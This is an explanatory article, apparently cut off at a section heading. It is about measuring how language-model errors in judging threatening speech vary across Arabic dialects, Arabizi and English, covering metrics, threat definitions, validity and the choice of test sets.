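# Measuring how LLM errors in judging threatening speech differ across languages and dialects

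## What the model judges and how it can be wrong

Threatening speech is text that communicates an intention to harm a target. Social media companies and some public authorities receive far more messages than their staff can read, so they use software to pick out possible threats. Much of that software now runs on language models, programs that learn statistical patterns from large collections of text. These programs make mistakes, which can differ in frequency or kind between languages and dialects. Linguists use the word variety for any distinct form of a language, such as a standard language or a regional or social dialect. An evaluator checks whether a system's errors differ between varieties by running it on texts from each one and comparing its answers with reference labels, which are human labels treated as correct.

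### From a message to a label

On 15 October 2017, a Palestinian construction worker posted a photograph of himself on Facebook, smiling beside a bulldozer with a coffee and a cigarette. The caption was one Arabic word, يصبحهم (*yisabbihhum*). Commenters on Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017) explained it as a shortened everyday blessing, roughly "may God give them a good morning". Facebook automatically translated it as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. Israeli police arrested the man on suspicion of incitement and released him once they understood the mistake (Magid, 2017, *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post*). The police confirmed the mistaken arrest, and the newspaper Haaretz reported that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post.

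The news reports mention no threat classifier, but the same word could easily be given to one. A text-only classifier would receive the caption without the smile or the bulldozer. Its operator might translate the caption into English first, a design known as translate-then-classify. Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen (2026), in *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models*, note that this can work well because English detectors are comparatively mature, but that it also passes translation errors to the classifier. Here the classifier would have to judge "hurt them", and no later stage could recover the blessing from those words.

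The model then produces a score, say 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the operator chooses a cut-off that turns the score into a label. This message gets the label "threat" if the cut-off is 0.5, but "not a threat" if it is 0.7. Lowering the cut-off catches more real threats but also flags more harmless messages.

Finally, a rule may delete the post automatically based on the label, or a moderator or police officer may review it first. A reviewer who reads Arabic can overturn a wrong label, but one who sees only the English translation will probably repeat the error.

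A wrong label does not show which stage went wrong. Language Log's readers proposed several explanations for the 2017 translation, but their discussion did not settle which was right. Some suspected that the software had confused the word with a similarly spelled verb, such as the one for "slaughter". Another found a rare dictionary sense of the correct verb, "to attack in the morning".

### Fine-tuned classifiers and prompted LLMs

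A fine-tuned classifier is a smaller language model that developers have trained further on labelled examples for one classification task. Those examples determine what it classifies as a threat, so developers who want a different definition have to relabel the examples and train the model again.

A large language model (LLM) is a general-purpose model that writes text in reply to instructions. To use one as a judge, the operator writes a prompt containing a definition, the message and perhaps a few worked examples, and asks for a one-word answer or a number. The operator can change the definition by editing the prompt. But answers can shift with the prompt's wording and with each new version of the model, so a test result applies only to the prompt and version tested. Dan and colleagues also report poor calibration, meaning that texts an LLM scores at 0.9 may not be toxic nine times in ten.

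*ArabicDialectSafety* (Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) compared classifiers with LLMs on 24,051 Arabic prompts of the kind people type to a chatbot. Annotators wrote the prompts and marked each one safe or unsafe. The best classifier, MARBERTv2, had already been trained on about a billion dialectal Arabic tweets before the researchers fine-tuned it on 16,836 of the prompts. The four LLMs got 14 examples each. On Macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that weighs both labels equally, MARBERTv2 scored 0.95 and the LLMs scored between 0.70 and 0.74.

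That gap is weak evidence about the strongest LLMs of late 2026, because the four compared were small open models with seven to nine billion parameters. The classifier also had an advantage because the same teams of writers produced its training examples and the test set. A much simpler program that weighted words and letter sequences scored 0.93, so vocabulary alone must have been enough to get most of the answers right.

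Some systems are both LLMs and classifiers. *AK_QMUL at ArGuard Shared Tasks* (2026), an entry in a competition on detecting harmful Arabic prompts, describes JAIS, an Arabic LLM that the team fine-tuned into a classifier. It scores each prompt on four labels: safe standard Arabic, unsafe standard Arabic, safe dialect and unsafe dialect. The system picks the label with the highest score, then drops the language variety and reports only "safe" or "unsafe".

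This rule can produce the label "unsafe" even when the safe classes have the higher combined score. Suppose the scores are 0.35 for unsafe standard Arabic, 0.33 for safe standard Arabic, 0.30 for safe dialect and 0.02 for unsafe dialect. The label is "unsafe", although the two safe scores add up to 0.63. An evaluator therefore needs to record how a system turns scores into labels, as well as which model it uses.

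The team added 7,607 safe prompts, all in standard Arabic, to a training pool of 19,236. By the paper's percentages, about 54% of the standard Arabic examples were then safe, compared with about 24% of the dialectal ones. A classifier trained on this mixture could learn to treat dialect itself as a sign of danger.

### Arabic and its varieties

More than 400 million people speak Arabic as a first language, but they rarely speak Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) at home. MSA is the formal language that Arab countries share and use in education, news broadcasts and formal writing. People use a dialect in conversation and in much of what they post online.

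The main regional groups of Arabic dialects are Maghrebi (Morocco, Algeria, Tunisia and Libya), Egyptian, Levantine (Syria, Lebanon, Jordan and Palestine), Iraqi and Gulf, with Yemeni often listed separately. They differ in grammar as well as vocabulary. *Automatic Arabic Dialect Identification Systems for Written Texts* (2020) gives the example of "I write", which begins with *a-* in most dialects of the Arabian Peninsula and with *n-* in Morocco. Further east, *n-* means "we", so a system that learned mostly from eastern dialects could mistake a Moroccan's statement about what he will do for a statement about what a group will do.

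Usage also varies within each group. In *Navigating Dialectal Bias and Ethical Complexities in Levantine Arabic Hate Speech Detection*, Haj Ahmed, Yew and colleagues (2024) write that "now" is *halla* in Jordan's cities and *hassa* in its countryside. They also write that *za'ran*, "thugs", is a strong insult in Lebanon but a weaker one in Syria.

Ordinary phrases that mean something else in another country are hard for a threat detector to judge. In the Levant, the Gulf and Egypt, people say *ya'tik al-'afiya*, "God give you health", to greet someone, thank them or acknowledge their hard work. In *Arabic Reflections with Maryait* (The Middlebury Campus, 2022), Maryait Khader, a teaching assistant in Arabic, recalls saying it every day to a Moroccan teacher, who looked back without smiling. After some days she learned that *'afiya* means "fire" in Moroccan Arabic, and that she had apparently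 been wishing fire on him.

Her story is a personal recollection, but the linguistics behind it is sound. Kossmann (2019) explains in *The Amazigh word for fire* that Maghrebi speakers use *'afiya*, literally "well-being", as a euphemism for fire because the usual Arabic word is associated with hell. *OSACT4 Shared Task on Offensive Language Detection* (2020) lists the same word as a difficulty for software that detects offensive Arabic. A system trained on Moroccan text might flag an Egyptian's thanks, and one trained on Egyptian text might miss a Moroccan's threat of arson.

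Idioms cause similar trouble within a single dialect. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a test of how well LLMs handle Saudi Arabic, includes an expression that literally means "hit it and catch it". Saudis use it to describe someone who acts first and deals with the consequences later.

Many people also write Arabic in Latin letters and numerals, a practice called Arabizi. The numerals stand for sounds that English and French lack, so the 7 in *7abibi* (*habibi*, "my love") represents the Arabic letter ح. Arabizi has no standard spelling, and *Romanized Arabic Across Dialects* (Keleg, Ben Abdallah and colleagues, 2026) cites a collection of Algerian comments that spelled the phrase for "God willing" 69 different ways. One spelling can also represent different words, as with *matar*, which can mean "airport" or "rain". Keleg and colleagues surveyed 189 Arabic speakers, and in each of the five countries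 they analysed, more people said they now used Arabizi less than said they used it more. Many still used it regularly, though the sample was not representative of any country.

Code-switching is the use of two or more languages or varieties within one message or conversation. Researchers have built collections of recorded speech that mix Egyptian Arabic with English, Tunisian Arabic with French, and Emirati Arabic with English, and *Dialectal Coverage And Generalization in Arabic Speech Recognition* (2024) tests software on all three. In writing, code-switching often occurs with Arabizi, because the writer does not have to change keyboards. A single short message may contain Arabic and French in the same alphabet, with nothing marking where one ends and the other begins.

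### Counting right and wrong answers

Take an invented set of 100 messages, of which 20 are threats according to the reference labels and 80 are not. The prevalence, the share of all texts that are threats, is 20%. System A flags 36 of the messages. Comparing its answers with the reference labels gives four counts:

| Reference label | System A flags it | System A does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
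| Threat (20) | 18 correct | 2 missed |
| Not a threat (80) | 18 wrongly flagged | 62 correct |

The false positive rate is the share of non-threats that the system flags as threats, here 18 of 80. The false negative rate is the share of threats that it misses, 2 of 20. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are threats, 18 of 36.

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each label. F1 combines precision (*P*) with recall (*R*), the share of texts with a given label that the system finds, by the formula 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). For threats, System A has a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 0.90, so its F1 is 0.64. For non-threats, its precision is 62/64 and its recall is 62/80, so its F1 is 0.86. Its macro-F1 is therefore 0.75.

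System B is more cautious. On the same messages it finds 10 of the 20 threats and wrongly flags 4 of the 80 non-threats.

| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 22.5% | 5% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 50% |
| Precision | 50% | 71% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The systems look equally good in the bottom row, but their errors cause different harms. System A wrongly flags 18 people, who may lose a post or an account, or get a visit from the police. System B misses 10 real threats, leaving their targets without protection. Haj Ahmed and colleagues describe both harms in hate-speech detection. Automated moderation has often removed posts containing *shaheed* ("martyr"), a word with religious and cultural importance that people use to honour the dead. Slurs specific to one region can stay up because the software was trained on other dialects.

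Now suppose that A and B are the same system, run on two different dialects. Its Macro-F1 is identical on both, but it falsely accuses speakers of one dialect more than four times as often and is five times as likely to miss threats that people receive in the other. An error disparity is a difference between varieties in the false positive rate or the false negative rate, and evaluators need to report the two rates separately to see it.

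Precision also depends on prevalence. If System A judged 10,000 messages of which only 100 were threats, with the same error rates as before, it would find 90 of the threats and wrongly flag about 2,230 other messages. Its precision would drop from 50% to about 4%. Two dialects with different shares of threats can therefore show different precision even when the error rates are the same.

### How much evidence concerns threats

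Very little research measures errors on threats separately for each dialect. *Toxic language detection* (Bensalem, Rosso and Zitouni, 2023) reviewed 54 available datasets of toxic Arabic and found only three that deal with violence. Most of the 54 mix several dialects, and only six have labels for language or dialect, so researchers usually cannot split the results by dialect.

One of the three, *Understanding and Detecting Dangerous Speech in Social Media* (Alshehri, Nagoudi and Abdul-Mageed, 2020), comes close to the subject. The researchers listed 57 verbs of physical harm from Modern Standard Arabic and four dialect groups and turned them into 286 phrases like "I will kill you". They searched Twitter for the phrases, labelled 5,011 of the tweets they found, and judged only about 1,375 (27%) to be threats. Many of the other tweets came from football fans boasting about "slaughtering" a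 rival team, or from people writing about love.

The study's best classifier had a Macro-F1 of about 0.60. This figure is probably pessimistic because the team deleted the search phrases from the tweets before training and testing, which removed much of the evidence a reader would use. In the test set, 41% of the tweets were threats, far more than in real streams. Even people who had posted a threatening tweet used one of the listed phrases in only about 0.17% of their tweets. The study gives no results by dialect.

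The evidence on differences between languages and dialects therefore has to come mostly from related labels such as hate speech, toxicity, sexism and unsafe prompts. Errors on these labels can show that a model has trouble with a dialect's words or spelling, which is likely to affect its judgments of threats too. They are a poorer guide to how large the effect on threats is, because the labels cover different content. For example, someone who asks a chatbot how to injure a colleague has written an unsafe prompt but hasn't threatened anyone.

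Zaghouani and colleagues' best classifier scored at least 0.95 on Modern Standard Arabic and on Syrian, Egyptian, Palestinian and Algerian Arabic, but only 0.85 on Moroccan Arabic. That is a reason to expect more errors on Moroccan threats too, though how many more is unknown. The published scores for each dialect average over the safe and unsafe labels, so they do not show directly whether the extra errors were false alarms or misses.

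## Defining a threat so that the label means the same in every language

To compare errors on Moroccan and Egyptian threats, an evaluator needs a written definition of a threat that annotators and models can apply to both. Without one, a gap in error rates may arise only because annotators of the Moroccan texts had a different idea of a threat from annotators of the Egyptian texts.

### What separates a threat from similar texts

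A threat communicates that the writer, or someone on the writer's side, intends harm. Many other texts contain violent or hostile words without communicating such an intention. The examples in this table are invented.

| Kind of text | Example | Why it is not a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Insult | "You're a worthless liar." | It expresses contempt but announces no harm. |
| Hate speech | "Those people are vermin." | It attacks a group for what it is but announces no harm. |
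| Incitement | "Somebody should burn his shop down." | It urges other people to do the harm. |
| Curse | "May God strike you dead." | The writer wishes for harm without offering to cause it. |
| Prediction | "You'll die if you keep driving like that." | The harm would not come from the writer. |
| Quotation | "He wrote 'I'll kill you', so I reported him." | The intention belongs to someone else. |
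| Joke | "Eat my last biscuit and I'll kill you." | Neither person would take the words literally. |
| Report of violence | "Gunmen killed two people at the market." | It describes something that has already happened. |

One message can belong to several of these categories. "We're coming tonight to burn you vermin out" is both hate speech and a threat, so annotators should decide whether a text is a threat separately from whether it is hateful or insulting. People often phrase threats as predictions, so predictions need particular care. "People who talk to the police get hurt" could be a friend's warning or a gang's message to a witness.

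### Definitions in research and law

*ThreatCore* (Bruni, Bardazzi and Tesconi, 2026) defines a threat as a statement meant to announce harm, injury or punishment to a target, mainly to frighten or pressure the target into or out of doing something. It divides threats into explicit ones, which state the intention openly, and implicit ones, which rely on hints, metaphor or outside context. The part about pressure fits blackmail well, but "I'm coming to kill you tonight" is a threat even though it contains no demand.

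Dangerous speech, which is distinct from threatening speech, is Susan Benesch's term for any expression that can make its audience more likely to condone or join in violence against another group. The Dangerous Speech Project, which she founded, judges a message together with its speaker, audience, context and medium, and holds that nobody can identify dangerous speech from content alone. A popular leader who compares a minority to cockroaches may produce dangerous speech without threatening anyone, while a death threat in a private message may have no effect on relations between groups.

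In US law, the First Amendment does not protect "true threats", a category the Supreme Court considered in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023). According to the U.S. Courts' *Facts and Case Summary*, Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, opening new accounts whenever she blocked him. A jury convicted him of stalking, and he received a 54-month sentence.

The Harvard Law Review explains that, under the Court's ruling, whether a statement is a threat depends on what it conveys to the person who receives it. To punish the speaker, the state must also prove at least recklessness, meaning that the speaker consciously ignored a substantial risk of harm. The Court added this requirement because people might otherwise keep quiet for fear of being misread.

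Justice Barrett argued in dissent that asking how a reasonable listener would understand the words protected speech enough, because that listener knows the whole factual context. The Harvard Law Review's commentary objects that the case was about stalking, in which the repeated contact causes the harm, and should never have become a test case for threat law.

### Why text cannot show the writer's state of mind

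Two people can post the same sentence, one as a bluff and one with a plan to act on it. An annotator or model that sees only the sentence cannot tell them apart.

Counterman, a stranger to the singer Coles Whalen, wrote to her for years, and some of his messages suggested that he was watching her. Another said, "Staying in cyber life is going to kill you". Whalen believed he was threatening her life, stopped walking alone and cancelled some performances. At the Supreme Court hearing, Chief Justice Roberts read that message aloud and joked that he couldn't promise he had never said it. A classifier that judges one message at a time would process it without the history and other messages that frightened Whalen.

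A threat label can therefore record, at most, what a text communicates to a reader, not whether the writer was reckless or had a plan. This limit also applies to ThreatCore. Its definition refers to the writer's intent, but its annotators worked from the text.

The definition also has to specify a reader who knows the variety in which the text is written. Popehat's *Supreme Court Clarifies "True Threats" First Amendment Exception* objects that a large and diverse country has no uniform "reasonable person". The problem is worse across dialects, since the same polite phrase can be a wish for fire to a Moroccan and a wish for health to an Egyptian.

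### ThreatCore's relabelling of older datasets

To build a collection of English texts that all followed one definition of a threat, Bruni and colleagues took texts that seven public datasets had marked as threats or violence. Most came from social media and Wikipedia discussions, and one dataset was synthetic. They also tried OLID, a Twitter dataset whose "targeted insult" label covers threats, but dropped it after seeing the results.

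A PhD candidate and a master's student, both fluent in English, labelled every text independently. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.91. Kappa is (*p* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), where *p* is the share of texts on which two annotators agree and *c* is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Dataset | Original label | Texts | Judged to be threats | Share |
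|---|---|---|---|---|
| BREE-HD | Sexist threat | 900 | 890 | 99% |
| DynHate | Threatening | 606 | 523 | 86% |
| ETHOS | Violence | 142 | 119 | 84% |
| Jigsaw Unintended Bias | Threat | 1,457 | 1,132 | 78% |
| ThreatGram101 | Non-judicial threat | 5,393 | 3,609 | 67% |
| Gab Hate Corpus | Threat | 918 | 417 | 45% |
| Latent Hatred | Threatening | 666 | 213 | 32% |
| BREE-HD | Non-sexist threat | 1,193 | 93 | 8% |
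| ThreatGram101 | Judicial threat | 4,658 | 148 | 3% |
| OLID | Targeted insult | 4,088 | 21 | 0.5% |

The annotators judged 4,510 of the 4,658 "judicial threats" to be non-threats. Many were slogans such as "Lock her up!", which call for legal punishment. An evaluator who scored models against the old labels would mark a model wrong for calling such slogans harmless.

The new labels are also questionable. Bruni and colleagues count "He needs to be tortured" as an explicit threat, although the writer does not say that they or an ally would do it. The sentence is closer to incitement under the distinctions above. Two annotators who both label it a threat will agree, so a high kappa cannot reveal the problem.

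After relabelling, the collection held 15,691 texts, of which only about 5% were implicit threats. The team therefore had LLMs write about 6,000 more threats, which the same annotators checked. The final set has 21,764 texts, and by the paper's figures LLMs wrote about 84% of its implicit threats. A model's score on those may be weak evidence of how well it recognises the hints that people use with each other.

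### How models did on ThreatCore

The team first tested Perspective API, a widely used moderation tool that gives each text a threat score. With a cut-off of 0.7, it caught 22.1% of explicit threats and 0.5% of implicit ones, and flagged under 1% of non-threats.

The LLMs tended to err in opposite directions. In the table below, a non-threat that a system put in either threat class counts as a false positive. The LLMs' recall figures treat an implicit threat labelled "explicit" as an error, so they overstate how many threats the models missed altogether.

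| System | False positive rate | Recall, explicit | Recall, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 1% | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Phi4 (14B) | 14% | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| GPT-oss (20B) | 34% | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 68% | 0.65 | 0.89 |

Llama 3.3 labeled two thirds of the non-threats as threats, while Phi4 used the label much more sparingly and missed over half of the implicit threats. The team then had the models identify who would act, what they would do and who would be harmed before choosing a label. Phi4's recall on implicit threats doubled to 0.91, but its false positive rate rose to about 21%. GPT-oss performed slightly worse overall.

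None of these systems is among the strongest of late 2026. The texts were all in English, and the study did not compare dialects. The study is good evidence that a threat label needs its own definition, but it does not estimate how much errors differ between Arabic varieties.

### The Arabic dataset of 2020

The tweets that Alshehri and colleagues collected are the nearest Arabic equivalent. They used "dangerous speech" to mean threats of physical harm, made to punish someone for doing or failing to do something.

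Of the 57 verbs on their list, the three researchers marked 50 as Gulf Arabic, 39 as Egyptian, 34 each as Levantine and Maghrebi, and 30 as Modern Standard Arabic, with many verbs belonging to several varieties. They drew the list from their own knowledge of Arabic, so a shorter list for one dialect does not mean that its speakers have fewer ways to threaten. They searched only for phrases in which "I" or "we" harm "you", because phrases with "he" or "they" as the subject were almost never threats.

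Two of the authors first labelled 1,000 tweets and reached a kappa of 0.57. They discussed their disagreements, wrote rules, added about 4,000 tweets and revised the labels they still disputed, which raised kappa to 0.90. The second kappa measures agreement after discussion, so it is not comparable with the 0.91 that ThreatCore's annotators reached independently.

Some of the rules would be hard to defend today. The annotators marked a threat as safe if it came with a friendly emoji, although someone who means harm can also use one. They marked ambiguous one-word threats as dangerous. Wording gave them little help, since conditional phrases such as "if you do that" appeared in 15.8% of the safe tweets and 11.4% of the dangerous ones. Written laughter was more informative, appearing in 9.9% of the safe tweets and 1.1% of the dangerous ones.

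The best classifier, a version of the 2018 language model BERT, had a Macro-F1 score of 59.6%, compared with 37.0% for a program that always answered "safe". Adding general offensive tweets to the training data did not help the model recognise threats, and its score fell to 54.1%.

### Whether the label measures threats

Construct validity is the degree to which a label measures what its users claim it measures. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, applied this idea from the social sciences to computer systems. Consistent labels are not necessarily valid. In *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026), five runs of an LLM gave almost identical scores, with correlations above 0.99, but this agreement did not show what the scores measured. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, make the same point about people, who can agree because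 they all misread the instructions in the same way.

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) lists several kinds of evidence for validity, including content evidence, which concerns whether the definition and the test texts include everything that belongs to the concept. A threat test made only from the Arabic phrases above would leave out implicit threats and any dialect verb its writers overlooked.

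Convergent evidence comes from comparing the label with another measure of the same concept. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) found that researchers most often do this by comparing LLM labels with "gold-standard" ones, and that the check is only as good as those labels. For example, a model that matched ThreatGram101's "judicial threat" label perfectly would have learned to find calls for arrest, whether or not those calls are threats.

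Discriminant evidence shows that the label does not merely follow a neighbouring concept such as rudeness or political anger. An evaluator can collect it by changing one thing at a time. Adding a swear word to "See you tomorrow" should not change the label, but replacing "He'll kill you if you go back" with "I'll kill you if you go back" should. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that an LLM judge has to pass both kinds of test. The judges they compared scored 0.945 for keeping a verdict when the change was irrelevant but 0.319 for changing it when the change mattered. The study did not test threats, but its result is a good reason to include both kinds of test.

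Consequential evidence is about what happens when people use the label. The Palestinian worker's arrest over a good-morning post is an extreme case. False alarms concentrated in one dialect could teach its speakers to avoid ordinary expressions online. Missed threats can also silence people, as Whalen's cancelled concerts show. A label may be good enough for choosing which posts a moderator reads first but not for justifying an arrest.

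### What it means to treat varieties equally

Measurement invariance is the condition that texts equal in the measured quality have the same chances of each score whatever variety they are in. The psychologist William Meredith gave the standard definition in 1993, and Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, restate it. Applied to threats, it becomes:

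P(*X* = *x* | *T* = *t*, *V* = *v*) = P(*X* = *x* | *T* = *t*), for every *x*, *t* and *v*

Here *X* is the system's score, *T* is how strongly the text communicates an intention to harm, and *V* is the text's language variety. The equation means that once *T* is known, the variety should not help predict the score. If a Moroccan text and an Egyptian text communicate the same threat equally clearly, the system should be equally likely to flag them.

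A gap in error rates does not prove that a system breaks this condition. Suppose it flags 5% of plainly harmless texts and 40% of borderline non-threats in every variety. If 10 of 100 Egyptian non-threats are borderline, its false positive rate on them will be 8.5%. If 50 of 100 Moroccan non-threats are borderline, the rate will be 22.5%. The system treats comparable texts the same way in both varieties, so the whole gap comes from the choice of texts. Statistical tests can help to tell whether a gap comes from the system or from the choice of texts.

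Invariance isn't enough on its own either, because a system that flags every text satisfies the equation. The condition also applies to the annotators. If they call a phrase a threat in dialect and a joke in standard Arabic, the reference labels are biased before any model runs.

Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, found that invariance failed within English. They used 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, a published set of hate-speech tests, and changed only the group each sentence mentioned. All four LLMs had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on non-hateful texts) above 0.95. But Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often.

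In one template, the speaker announced a murder. GLM-5.3-Flash described the version about "that woman" as hyperbole aimed at an individual, and the version about "that trans person" as an explicit threat of violence. Such explanations may not reflect how a model reached its answer, but the model did label the two versions differently. This study concerned hate speech and target groups, so it cannot show how large a gap between dialects would be.

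### How a definition changes a model's errors

Giving a model a clearer definition may not narrow the gap and could widen it. Wang and Song added HateCheck's own definition, which names sex as a protected characteristic. The gap for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points for Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 for DeepSeek, but these changes are small enough to be chance. The definition did not mention immigrants, and Hy4's gap for them grew from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Hy4's explanations for 13 new misses included the statement that immigrants were not on the list. A threat definition that lists shooting and stabbing but leaves out arson could cause the same kind of error.

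The same definition can also have opposite effects on different models. In the bachelor's thesis *What Types of Hate Speech Samples Do LLMs Struggle With?*, Dragomir (2026) gave two small LLMs seven definitions of hate speech and the same 3,728 English test sentences. The table shows four of the definitions.

| Definition in the prompt | Llama 3 (8B): false positives / false negatives | Qwen 2.5 (7B): false positives / false negatives |
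|---|---|---|
| Basic | 43% / 3% | 31% / 5% |
| Restrictive | 36% / 7% | 23% / 7% |
| Based on Reddit's policy | 32% / 6% | 28% / 3% |
| Based on Croatian criminal law | 47% / 2% | 21% / 18% |

Compared with the basic definition, the Croatian one made Llama flag more harmless sentences and made Qwen miss more than three times as many hateful ones. Llama's overall accuracy stayed between 84% and 86% under all seven definitions, so it did not reflect most of the change. The thesis kept the original reference labels throughout, so some of these "errors" may be correct answers under the definition in the prompt. An evaluator who changes the definition also has to relabel the texts.

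Under every definition, both models often flagged people who quoted hate speech to condemn it. Llama classified only 3% of these quotations correctly under the basic definition, and its best result was 34%. A threat detector with the same weakness would flag victims who copy a threat into a complaint.

Exceptions can also increase some errors. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) told the model Mistral that attacks on someone's personality, ideas or opinions are not hate speech. Its error rate fell from 35% to 23% on misleading but harmless sentences and rose from 21% to 29% on hate speech with altered spelling. If a long list of exceptions for jokes and idioms has a similar effect on threats, the model will raise fewer false alarms but miss more real threats, so an evaluator should measure both error rates before adopting such a list.

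### Arabic expressions that mention death or violence

A religious phrase can appear in a threat without being what makes it a threat. In a tweet that Alshehri and colleagues labelled dangerous, the writer swears "by the Lord of the Great Throne" that war will begin and tells the people addressed, "we will burn you". Without the oath, the writer would still be announcing harm.

A speaker who says the curse *Allah yakhdak* ("may God take you") wishes death on someone but leaves it to God, without saying what they themselves will do. The curse is hostile and can frighten people, but it is not a threat on its own. "May God take you, and I'll help him tonight" would be a threat because the speaker also says they will act.

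The topic often determines whether violent wording is hyperbole, as when football fans boast of "slaughtering" a rival team. In messages about love, "burn" can mean pain or longing. But exaggerated wording can also carry a real threat. The team's list of threatening phrases includes "I drink your blood" and "I erase you from the face of the earth", though no one would carry out either literally. Annotators should therefore ask what the writer means to do rather than whether the literal act is possible.

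Some endearments refer to the speaker's own death. Levantine speakers say *to'oborni*, "may you bury me", to a child or someone they love, meaning they hope never to outlive that person. A model that reacts to words about burial could mistake this for a death threat.

Alshehri and colleagues' search required a first-person subject and a second-person object, so it could not have found *Allah yakhdak* or *to'oborni*. Their dataset therefore cannot be used to measure how often a model mistakes such expressions for threats unless an evaluator adds them.

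### A definition for annotators and models

The following wording draws on these distinctions. Annotators and models should receive the same text, including the boundary cases.

> Threatening speech is text that a reader who knows its language variety would understand to mean that the writer, or someone acting with the writer, intends to physically harm a person or group. Physical harm includes death, injury, sexual violence, abduction, destruction of property and anything comparable. A threat can be direct, implied or conditional. It does not need a demand, an insult or a violent word. Use only the text and the context provided. Do not guess whether the writer would carry out the harm. Answer "threat", "not a threat" or "cannot tell".

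This definition is narrower than ThreatCore's, which also covers non-physical punishment. It is wider than Alshehri and colleagues' because the harm does not have to be retribution. An organisation with different legal duties can change the list of harms, provided it makes the same change for every language and dialect.

Annotators use "Cannot tell" when a text has two plausible readings and the context does not settle which is meant. Forcing them to choose would hide that doubt. How to treat such texts is part of the wider problem of annotator disagreement.

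| Boundary case | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "I'll slaughter you if you do anything." | Threat | A condition does not remove the intention. |
| "We'll slaughter you on Friday", from one football fan to another before a match | Not a threat | In this context the verb means winning. |
| "People who talk to the police get hurt", from a defendant's friend to a witness | Threat | The context implies who would cause the harm. |
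| "Tell your brother we're coming to kill him." | Threat | The target does not have to be the recipient. |
| "She should be killed." | Not a threat | It does not say that the writer's side will act. Record it separately as possible incitement. |
| "Lock her up!" | Not a threat | It calls for legal punishment. |
| "He told you he'd burn your house down, and I'm bringing the petrol." | Threat | The writer adopts the threat that he reports. |
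| "I'd like to kill you", with no other messages | Cannot tell | It could be anger, a joke or a real wish to do harm. |
| "I'll kill you", with a laughing emoji and no other messages | Cannot tell | The emoji suggests a joke but does not establish one. |
| "May you bury me", from a Lebanese mother to her son | Not a threat | It is an expression of love. |

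## Choosing test texts across dialects, scripts and mixed language

A system can show a large gap between Arabic and English on one set of texts and no gap on another. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested how well Perspective API found hate speech in three kinds of text. The scores below are average precision, which summarises precision over all cut-offs.

| Texts | Arabic | English |
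|---|---|---|
| HateCheck, short sentences written as tests | 89.6% | 95.1% |
| Existing research datasets | 18.7% | 58.9% |
| 20,000 random tweets per language from one day | 10.2% | 10.1% |

English was 40 points ahead of Arabic on the research datasets and level with it on the random tweets. Average precision rises with the share of hateful texts in a set, so these figures partly reflect how common such texts were in each set. They also concern hate speech and a 2024 version of the tool. But if an evaluator had used only one of the three sets, their conclusion about Arabic would have depended on which one.

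### Four sources of test text

| Source | Comparison it permits | What it distorts |
|---|---|---|
| Messages found in use | Error rates on what people really post in each variety | Topics and users differ along with the variety |
| Messages written by native speakers | Error rates on the same kinds of message in every variety | Writers follow instructions and may drift into standard Arabic |
| Translations of one shared set | The same content in each variety, pair by pair | Wording follows the original, and local idioms disappear |
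| Automatic dialect conversions | The same pairs, at low cost | The converter's mistakes look like the tested system's mistakes |

Only messages that people actually posted can show how often a system errs in practice, but they make it hard to tell why it errs. In the HateDay tweets, political hate made up 66% of the hate in German and none of it in Arabic. A difference in error rates between those two samples could come from the topic as easily as from the language. Comparing Arabic dialects raises the same problem if the Moroccan messages are about football and the Iraqi ones are about an election.

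Native speakers can write test texts to fill gaps in the found messages, but they do not always write in dialect. In *AraSafe*, Mubarak, Mohamed and Hawasly (2025) had 110 recruits write chatbot prompts in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA), their own dialect and, where appropriate, English. A dialect-identification program classified 84% of the 12,141 sampled prompts as MSA, and a manual check of 500 put the share at about 90%. An evaluator who needs dialect should therefore set a quota for it. Each region also needs enough writers. *AraSafe* had 74 from Egypt but only two from the Maghreb, too few to represent how people across that region write.

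Translation holds the content constant. In *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (Al Kautsar, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026), native speakers rewrote 3,471 MSA dialogues in the dialects of 13 countries. They were told to avoid literal translation, and a second speaker checked the result, but some translations still had the sentence structure of MSA. In a threat test, that would probably make the dialects look easier than they are. A set that starts in MSA would also leave out expressions such as *to'oborni* and *ya'tik al-'afiya*. Writing part of the shared set in each dialect and translating it into the other varieties would reduce both problems.

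Al Kautsar and colleagues also had LLMs convert the dialogues from MSA into dialect. They scored the output for dialectness, from 0 for MSA to 1 for highly dialectal text. The human translations and GPT-5's both averaged 0.61, but those of Hala-9B, a smaller Arabic model, averaged 0.06, so it had left the dialogues almost entirely in MSA. In a related task, the models continued a conversation in a given country's dialect. A language-identification program detected the right dialect in 45% of GPT-5's replies and 51% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, although some of the mismatches may be the program's own errors.

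Newer models may do better, but a high rating from an LLM is weak evidence that they do. When GPT-5 rated the translations out of 5, it gave its own 4.53 and the human ones 3.86. Native speakers should check every converted threat, because the conversion can also soften or drop the threat.

### Assigning a variety to a text

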